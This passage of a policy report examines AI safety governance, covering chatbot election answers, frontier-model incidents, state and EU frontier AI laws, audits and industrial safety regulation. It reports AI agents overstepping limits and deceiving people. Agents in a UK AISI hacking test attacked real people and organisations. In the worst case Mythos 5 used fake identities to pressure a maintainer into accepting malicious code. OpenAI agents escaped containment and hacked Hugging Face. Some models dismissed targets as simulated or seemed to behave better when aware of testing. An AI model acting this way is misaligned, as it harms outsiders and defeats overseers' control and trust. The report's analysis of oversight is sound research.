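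*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that 29% of answers to generic English questions were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. That is higher than NPR's overall figure, mostly because of incomplete and unclear answers. Inaccurate and outdated answers made up 12%, close to the 14% that NPR reported, but the two tests used different questions, so the match may be a coincidence.

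To settle the dispute over Claude, someone would have to ask both versions the same questions on the same day and publish both sets of scores. Without that, "comparable" could cover a fairly large difference. The dispute does show that a developer who says testers used the wrong version has only a partial defence, because real apps also use the developer interface, and a voter who asks one of them a question can't know which safeguards are running.

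### The UK institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking attempts.

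Giving the agent internet access and turning off the classifiers were both common practice, since testers want to see a model's full ability. But these choices removed two barriers between a bad decision by the agent and people outside the test. Internet access let the agent contact millions of strangers it couldn't have reached from a sealed network. If it decided to trick one of them, there was no safeguard designed to block the attempt, because the classifiers were off.

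In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a human maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had built monitoring to watch the test as it ran, and AISI learned of the activity only on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic.

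The institute cautioned that its set-up had to some degree enabled the behaviour, and that the public can't get these models in this configuration. That is more reassuring about the public than about Project Glasswing's customers, who get Mythos 5 without the classifiers and may well give it internet access. But they presumably aren't asking it to break into a network by any available route, and that instruction is also an important part of the configuration.

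The model mattered as well. The set-up was broadly the same for all seven, but the results were not:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The other five models averaged only about nine runs each, too few to rule out an occasional lapse. Even so, the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest is hard to attribute to the setting. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about people misusing models. When an agent acts by itself, its own tendencies become part of the danger, and it carries them into the next setting.

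In a number of runs, the agent went outside the challenge because an error in the instructions led it to believe that it could not solve the challenge otherwise. But agents also did this in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear from earlier models that this instruction was necessary.

In October, Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations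 where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported in a summary of the work that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks.

These results count against any safeguard that relies on a model behaving better once it knows that a situation is real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a fully simulated exercise from the month before, in which OpenAI's Astra attacked outside targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The classifiers were off in that exercise too, so it shows what Astra attempts but not how much would get past the safeguards in OpenAI's products.

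Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Anthropic and the institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. It is hard to tell which from the replays, because the newer models also said more often that they were in a test.

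The institute concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and said it would now have to justify internet access each time. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar point about that summer's incidents in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. In Martin's view, nobody was monitoring the tests in any of these cases.

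### Can people supervise the model instead?

When rule-writers can't predict the setting, they often require a person there to check what the AI does. Ben Green reviewed 41 of these policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by a computer, some stressed that officials must be free to overrule it, and others asked for human involvement that was "meaningful".

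Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. They tend to defer to a computer's advice even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias, and when they overrule it they often make the decision worse. Green also argued that the policies cause harm by creating a false sense of security, which leads agencies to adopt faulty systems they might otherwise have rejected, and by letting the agency and the vendor blame the person who was supposed to be watching when something goes wrong.

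Newer studies mostly support the worry about ability. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it wasn't. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but not nearly enough to make the radiologists a dependable check.

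Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone. The pair tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If this pattern holds, human review will often add less as models improve, at least on the tasks covered by these experiments, few of which involved an AI that was hiding something.

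Supervising AI can also weaken the skills that supervision depends on. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one growth in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics adopted the AI, but in only 22% of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the drop.

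There is also good evidence on the other side. A Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, which Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, used AI to sort mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Radiologists found at least as many cancers as with the usual two readers, and did 44% less reading. The trial differed from Dratsch's experiment partly in design. The Swedish clinics directed the radiologists' attention to the cases most likely to need it, and the researchers measured whether the whole arrangement worked. Green had proposed something similar. Before an agency started using an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people could supervise it as planned.

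In AISI's test, too, a person stopped the worst attack. The project's maintainer had no duty to supervise the institute's agent and probably didn't know it existed. But they had authority over the project, and the malicious code could go in only if somebody approved it. Many office workers who supervise agents are in a weaker position. If an agent asks for permission 300 times a day and one request in 3,000 is dangerous, the worker will be right to click "yes" for about two working weeks for each dangerous request. AISI itself said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

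### What each side can know

A developer can specify a lot from a distance. It controls the training and the filters on its own servers, can set conditions in its contracts, and can tell customers which configuration it tested. It also sees patterns that no single customer could, such as people in a dozen countries using the same trick to get around a filter in one week.

A developer can't see whether the customer's reviewer has time to read the requests, or whether an agent has inherited a former employee's passwords. Local facts are also hard for it to know. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places in the United States vary by state, county and precinct, and change with each election. A developer can tell its model to prefer official sources, but the county election office, not the developer, knows when a polling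 place has moved.

The customer may not know how the model tends to go wrong. Few businesses would have guessed from a product page that an agent could respond to a difficult task by inventing people. A written duty to "use the model responsibly" doesn't give them that knowledge, just as a policy requiring meaningful oversight doesn't give a clerk more time.

A developer may not know how its own tests are configured when a partner has built them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions in some partner-built tests described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic did not know about some of these connections for months. In the summer of 2026, it searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found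 three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of connected tests that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

AISI was better placed than almost any business would be, because it built the test, chose the permissions, knew that the filters were off, and employs specialists in how models misbehave. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable.

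## Do legal duties and outside checks close the gap?

When an organisation misjudges its own precautions, as AISI did, outsiders may be the first to notice. Several governments now require AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, which gives someone outside the company a legal reason to check. Most of these laws address the policy-practice gap, because they punish a company for breaking its rules but let it write them. Only the European Union's scheme also covers whether the rules are good enough, and the EU has been able to fine companies under it for just four months.

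### Four ways to turn a promise into a duty

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, through causes such as weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control. If a company doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

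California therefore enforces rules that each company wrote for itself. This makes breaking a commitment more expensive but doesn't make the commitment any stronger. A company that promises "appropriate" testing still decides, at least at first, what is appropriate. It can also rewrite the framework, even to weaken a commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The publication requirement should make it harder to weaken a commitment without telling anyone.

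New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model with some additions. The EU's Code of Practice is instead a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that don't sign it have to show compliance by other means.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer, in more detail | The developer | The developer, following the Code's measures |
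| What outsiders check | Adherence | Adherence | Adherence | Adherence and adequacy |
| Who checks | State officials | State officials | A private auditor every year, and state officials | The EU's AI Office, with independent evaluators |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
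| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Similar to California's | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, California's largest fine for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue, and the EU's would be $1.5 billion, or 3%. California's fine might have no noticeable effect on the finances of a company that size, although the bad publicity could cost it more.

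The EU goes furthest in checking whether safety measures are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, while Meta has declined. Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. It should also bring in independent evaluators, ideally for at least 20 working days, unless the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed. Officials can challenge the company's argument and, under the Act, require it to restrict or withdraw a model. But they start from the company's own argument, which relies on a standard of acceptable risk that the company proposed.

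In Illinois, the auditor's job is narrower. The auditor must understand the safety of frontier models and have no financial stake in the company, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though it can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises. The auditor then reports whether the company substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. This audit would catch falsified records but would not test whether the models are safe.

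Even this much outside checking was hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, reports that New York's legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California's added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. In both states, companies now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed and that those that became law mostly reflected what companies already did. High compliance with such a law would therefore be weak evidence that it had changed anyone's behaviour.

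### The case for "trust but verify"

The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, published the fullest defence of California's approach in November 2026. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

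*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, agrees that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic, for example, changed its threshold for automated research twice within five months, and a legislature could hardly have kept up. A detailed testing law written in 2023 would probably have focused on what a single chatbot tells a single user, and might not have mentioned hundreds of agents working together.

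The argument depends on verification, but SB 53 relies much more on trust. The law gives officials documents to read but doesn't require anyone independent to test a model or inspect a company. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They consider the law a critical first step that later policies should build on.

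People who could do the verifying are also scarce. Of the report's writers and advisers, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves suggest that regulators and companies will recruit from the same small group, and companies can usually pay more. They are not evidence that any of the three people was biased.

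### A hack that nobody had to report

Seven months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require actual harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face was a clear loss of control, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

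The fourth kind comes closer to covering what the agents did. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking rather than deception of the company, so the exception for tests may not apply. Whether the agents' conduct amounted to deception and showed a greater risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement.

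California's reporting rule also fell short of its purpose. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that timely reports of critical incidents let the government monitor and respond to emerging dangers. But the rule, as officials read it, did not cover one of the most informative AI incidents so far. A law that requires reports only after injuries will miss near misses, which are the least harmful way to learn about a catastrophe in advance. The EU Code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline, which looks like a better fit, but in July the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

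State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

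OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, but the worst episode in AISI's test might not, because Mythos 5 tried to persuade a maintainer to accept malicious code rather than to obtain confidential information. The early July incident in which agents took over one of OpenAI's own services would not qualify, because no other organisation was the victim. However, OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of developers' internal systems.

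### What California did next

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on outside checks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 creates a system for certifying "independent verification organisations". An analysis for the California Assembly describes these as in effect super-auditors that could judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum, which would make adequacy part of the review. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued the same month, adds that the verifiers would recommend ways to reduce the risks they find.

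The order also convened a group of experts, whose advice led to a much larger proposal. In November, the Governor of California (2026) recommended in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as at release. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

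These recommendations would change who writes the rule, which SB 53 did not do. They would also cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened. None of them is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI developers, urged Newsom to call a special session. Legislators removed outside evaluation from SB 53 only last year, so the details could still change a lot.

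### Suing under older laws

On 16 November 2026, while legislators were considering new rules, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two existing laws over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large.

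Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that its testing was strictly controlled. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and put growth ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but then refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

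Boone reported OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out for a problem that all the leading developers have found. The company said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Its spokesperson also said that OpenAI had notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

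The two legal claims match the two gaps fairly well. A claim about misleading statements concerns adherence, because it compares what OpenAI told the public with what its staff did. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. If Bonta can show that the testing endangered the public, OpenAI may be liable even if it fully followed its framework, and a company with no framework could face the same claim. Nuisance law can therefore address whether a framework is adequate, but only after the damage or danger has appeared, and the judge has to learn the subject during the case.

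Smalley reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation. The maximum under SB 53 is 400 times that. California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation, so the total could still be large. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the practices, and he wants a court to order the company to change them. These remedies would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

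The figure of 80 incidents, if it is right, came out because the attorney general's office asked. SB 53's reporting duty depends on the company deciding that an incident qualifies, and most of the 80 presumably did not qualify. An investigator with a subpoena can ask about everything, although Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoena with "self-serving blog posts" and heavily redacted messages.

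In the same month, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law, seeking court orders rather than money. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several developers were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar losses of control.

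Neither case directly tests whether a company must follow the framework it published under SB 53. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers would be a better test, because it compares a document the law requires with what the company then released.

### Auditors inside and outside the company

A regulator who reads a framework and a system card sees what the company chose to write down. Checking whether the company follows its framework requires access to records and staff, and there are two main proposals for who should have that access.

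Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that developers should employ their own auditors, as banks and large manufacturers already do. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board instead of its senior managers, and they examine whether its risk management is adequate and effective. They could look for safeguards that have stopped working, and could give the board a more accurate account of the risk than it might get from executives who want to launch a product. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices.

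*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside reviewers check whether a company has followed its framework. The company and reviewer would have to settle who does the review and when, what the reviewer can see, how to judge compliance, what to publish, and what the company should do about the findings. Homewood and colleagues offer minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive answers to each question, so a company could start small. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but warn that they cost money, could embarrass the company and could expose its secrets.

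Reviewers can find gaps only in the services they check. Suppose a company runs its model on 20 services and a filter is off on one. A reviewer who tests five services at random has a 25% chance of finding the gap. One who tests every service on the company's list will find it unless that service is missing from the list. Anthropic's contractor platforms were missing from its first risk report, so even a careful reviewer who relied on that report would not have known that the weapons filters were off there.

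Compliance reviews also cannot show whether the planned tests are adequate. A reviewer could confirm that OpenAI had run ExploitGym as planned without learning that 198 of its tasks may have been unsolvable.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has tried the harder job of judging whether a company's argument about risk is right. Its criticism of the February 2026 risk report did not mean it thought the risk was high, since a badly supported claim can still be true.

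In October 2026, METR published a review of a different claim by Anthropic, that as of July the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

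A made-up example shows why the reason matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 50% chance that a capable model would try, and a 50% chance that it would get past the safeguards. The overall risk is 0.25%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable and nothing else changes, the risk is 12.5%. The company could follow the same framework just as faithfully for both models, and it would get the same mark in an adherence audit.

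METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic, and could not have known it. This is the best argument for giving outsiders confidential access, but at present that access depends largely on the company's invitation. Anthropic chose to invite METR, its policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances, and a company with a worse record has less reason to invite reviewers.

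### What happened in other industries

AI regulation is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. Researchers have measured the effects of similar efforts by governments and trade associations in other fields, where they could compare pollution or injuries before and after.

**Voluntary codes.** In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes for managing safety and pollution that its members had to adopt. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using the toxic emissions that thousands of chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. Members tended to be dirtier than comparable companies before the programme started, and they improved more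 slowly than non-members afterwards. No outsider verified compliance in those years, and members faced no explicit penalty for falling short. King and Lenox suggest that badly performing companies may have joined because the programme's good name would protect them.

Companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the researchers could not measure. But a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using different methods, also found that the programme made pollution worse. In a companion study, the same two researchers found that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by about 69%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms its neighbours. A voluntary code may work where following it is already in the company's interest. An AI developer would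 likewise be harmed directly by a rogue agent that wrecked its systems, but most of the harm would fall on other people if its model helped a stranger build a weapon.

**Plans that the law requires.** Fourteen American states made factories study their own use of toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing it. The factories set their own goals and usually didn't have to carry out the plan. SB 53 is similar, but it also requires companies to follow what they write. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without such planning laws. Factories under a planning law cut their toxic releases by nearly 30% more than the others and did more to avoid producing toxic waste.

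So compulsory planning can work even when the regulated company writes the plan. It probably worked because factory managers who were required to look for savings found some they had missed, such as solvent they were buying and then throwing away. That would also explain why the effect seems to have faded after about six years, once they had made the cheap improvements. An AI developer that has to write down its precautions may likewise discover that nobody maintains a list of its services, but it is less likely to find that delaying a profitable model would save money.

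**Surprise inspections.** The best evidence comes from California's workplace safety agency, which chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces that the agency had inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced jobs or sales.

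Because inspections were assigned at random, the difference is unlikely to come from safer companies volunteering. The inspectors' power to fine employers may have mattered. Amelia Haviland and colleagues found that injuries at Pennsylvania factories fell by roughly a fifth in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but not noticeably after one that didn't. Their study was not randomised, however, and the factories that were fined probably had more to fix.

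**Audits that companies order for themselves.** Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

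Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the employers without a published audit had broken the law. The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces a person's decision, and the employer judges whether its tool does. An employer may therefore publish nothing because it thinks its tool isn't covered or because it is ignoring the law. Even an employer that publishes an audit has only reported how often its tool selects people of each sex and race, because the law sets no standard for the results. When New York State's comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement, auditors found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies in which city officials had found one problem.

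### Why some of these schemes worked

The successful inspections had several advantages over New York's hiring law. The agency chose whom to inspect and did not wait for a complaint, and employers could be fined for what the inspector found. Under the hiring law, employers decided for themselves whether they were covered, and the city relied mostly on complaints from applicants who had no way of knowing that a tool had rejected them.

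Compulsion alone doesn't explain the difference, since the hiring law was compulsory too. Who wrote the plan doesn't matter very much either, because the factories in Bennear's study wrote their own. They also had a duty to investigate their own plant in detail, which Responsible Care's members seem to have lacked, and in many cases the investigation paid for itself.

Outside auditors don't solve the problem if they depend on the company. In Gujarat, in western India, polluting factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. The researchers also worked with the state regulator to test a different system at randomly selected factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid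 them from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

Companies would find it harder to dispute that California's SB 53 covers them than that the hiring law does, because a company can't easily deny that it has $500 million in revenue or trained a very large model. SB 53 is weaker on checking, since it relies largely on what developers report, and developers first judge which incidents qualify. The EU's evaluators and California's proposed independent testers would add the outside inspection that is missing.

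These schemes all dealt with dangers that people could measure. The inspectors in Levine's study could see when a machine guard was missing, and the auditors in Duflo's could measure a chimney's emissions with a probe. An evaluator who visits an AI developer can confirm that a filter is on, but may be no better than the company at distinguishing a well-behaved model from one that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

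Illinois has copied some of the right precautions. It bars auditors who have a financial interest and bans fees that depend on the findings. But when its audits begin in 2028, each developer will still choose and pay its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

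## What would make a framework hold up under different conditions?

Even an independent auditor can do little with a rule so vague that a company can hardly break it. A company that promises to "evaluate the model before deployment" can keep that promise by running almost any test at almost any point before release. Some critics want stricter wording that leaves staff less to decide. Others, including the man who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, think strict wording has already done some harm.

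### The case for strict rules

Commercial pressure can influence the decisions a framework leaves to people's discretion. For example, a tester might have to decide whether a model gives "significant" help with a weapon two weeks before a launch that colleagues have spent months preparing. The tester could lean towards an answer that allows the launch without anyone lying. A fixed trigger, such as a test score above 50%, leaves less room for this bias, and outsiders who know the score can check how the company responded.

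Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a result "should not count", because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to dismiss the result. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a release depends on the decision.

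ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, says that over the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from or found ways around their safety promises. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, blames competitive pressure and the fact that no one verifies or enforces the rules companies write for themselves. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, wants the frameworks to be more detailed. More detail would help outsiders notice a breach, but several of the commitments that companies dropped were already fairly strict. The record is therefore better evidence for outside enforcement than for strict wording.

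### The case for judgement

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains why he pushed for Anthropic's rewrite. He argues that a rigid commitment helps guard against bad decisions if its writers predicted the future well, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. He lists three problems with a commitment that turns out to be wrong: safety staff spend their time on compliance instead of their most important work, people who find the rule unreasonable follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and the rule can turn colleagues against safety measures in general.

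His best example concerns the weapons threshold. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had written its first policy expecting that a model would visibly cross a line, but there turned out to be a wide grey zone. A rule with a fixed consequence needs a line somewhere in that zone, and any choice will be partly arbitrary.

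Detailed rules also go out of date. The first version of Anthropic's policy required testers to use 1% of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities, and to leave a sixfold safety margin. Anthropic dropped both figures after about a year, partly for this reason.

A strict rule may not produce much effort. Karnofsky reports that the push towards ASL-3 was urgent, but that the next level seemed so daunting that staff could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope the deadline came late. He works for the company that benefits from the looser policy, so his general conclusion deserves some suspicion. His observation about effort is more persuasive, because people rarely work hard towards a target they think they can't reach.

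Instead of detailed rules, Anthropic now recommends that AI developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, but it concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Anthropic did produce an argument in its first risk report, but METR (2026) considered it inadequate. Requiring an argument works only if somebody else can reject it, and Anthropic says third parties should eventually have that role.

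### Two models of safety rules

Researchers who study factories, railways and oil rigs have had this dispute for decades. In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two ways of thinking about them. In the first, experts write complete and stable rules, managers impose them on the people doing the work, and any violation is bad behaviour to be stopped. In the second, rules develop from the work itself, the workers are the experts, and much of their skill lies in adapting rules to situations the rule-writers did not foresee.

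Surveys of railway staff help explain the appeal of the second model. In a Dutch survey that Elling published in 1991, 95% of workers said they could never finish the job on time if they followed all the rules, and about three-quarters said the rules sometimes contradicted each other. When Rebecca Lawton asked British shunters, who couple and move wagons, why people broke rules, the most common answers included speed, inexperience and time pressure. They cited laziness much less often, and punishment would not have relieved the time pressure.

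Workers' judgement can also be wrong. *Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007), an observational study of road maintenance crews, describes two kinds of risk. Some major dangers remain even when a crew follows best practice, and other risks have known consequences that people underestimate. A crew's experience is a poor guide to the second kind, since a shortcut can seem harmless for years. *Rationalizing violation* (2016) describes the literature as sharply divided over rule-breaking, with some researchers seeing it as dangerous disorder and others as a reasonable way to cope.

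In their companion paper, Hale and Borys try to learn from both models. They put monitoring and adapting the rules at the centre of safety management, so writing a rule is only part of the job. If half the staff break a rule every week, a manager following this advice would first check whether the rule is any good.

The second model depends on workers learning from results. An engineer who maintains a filter does, because customers complain when it blocks too much and testers report when it blocks too little. Someone who judges whether an AI model could help with a biological weapon may never find out if the judgement was right, and also works for a company with a lot of money at stake. So AI developers have good reason to trust local judgement about how to run a test or build a filter, but less reason to trust it about whether a bad result should stop a launch.

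In 1998, Hale and Paul Swuste distinguished three kinds of rule that fit this division. A rule can set a goal, prescribe an exact action, or prescribe a process for deciding what to do. A safety framework could be strict about the process, including who decides, by when and on what evidence, while leaving the exact actions open.

### Fix the result and leave the method open

A rule about results sets what staff must achieve and lets them find the best way to do it. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the list of specific controls in its ASL-3 standard with a description of the protection those controls had to provide. The safeguards on generally released models still had to withstand intensive attempts to break them, while internal use and testing required access controls and monitoring. Engineers could then adopt a better filter without asking the board to amend the policy.

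Rules that require a result but leave the method open work when someone can measure the result before much harm occurs. New Zealand relaxed its building rules in 1991, letting builders use new materials and designs if the finished building performed well. Many houses leaked, but the rot took years to show. By 2009, consultants estimated that about 42,000 homes had the problem and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

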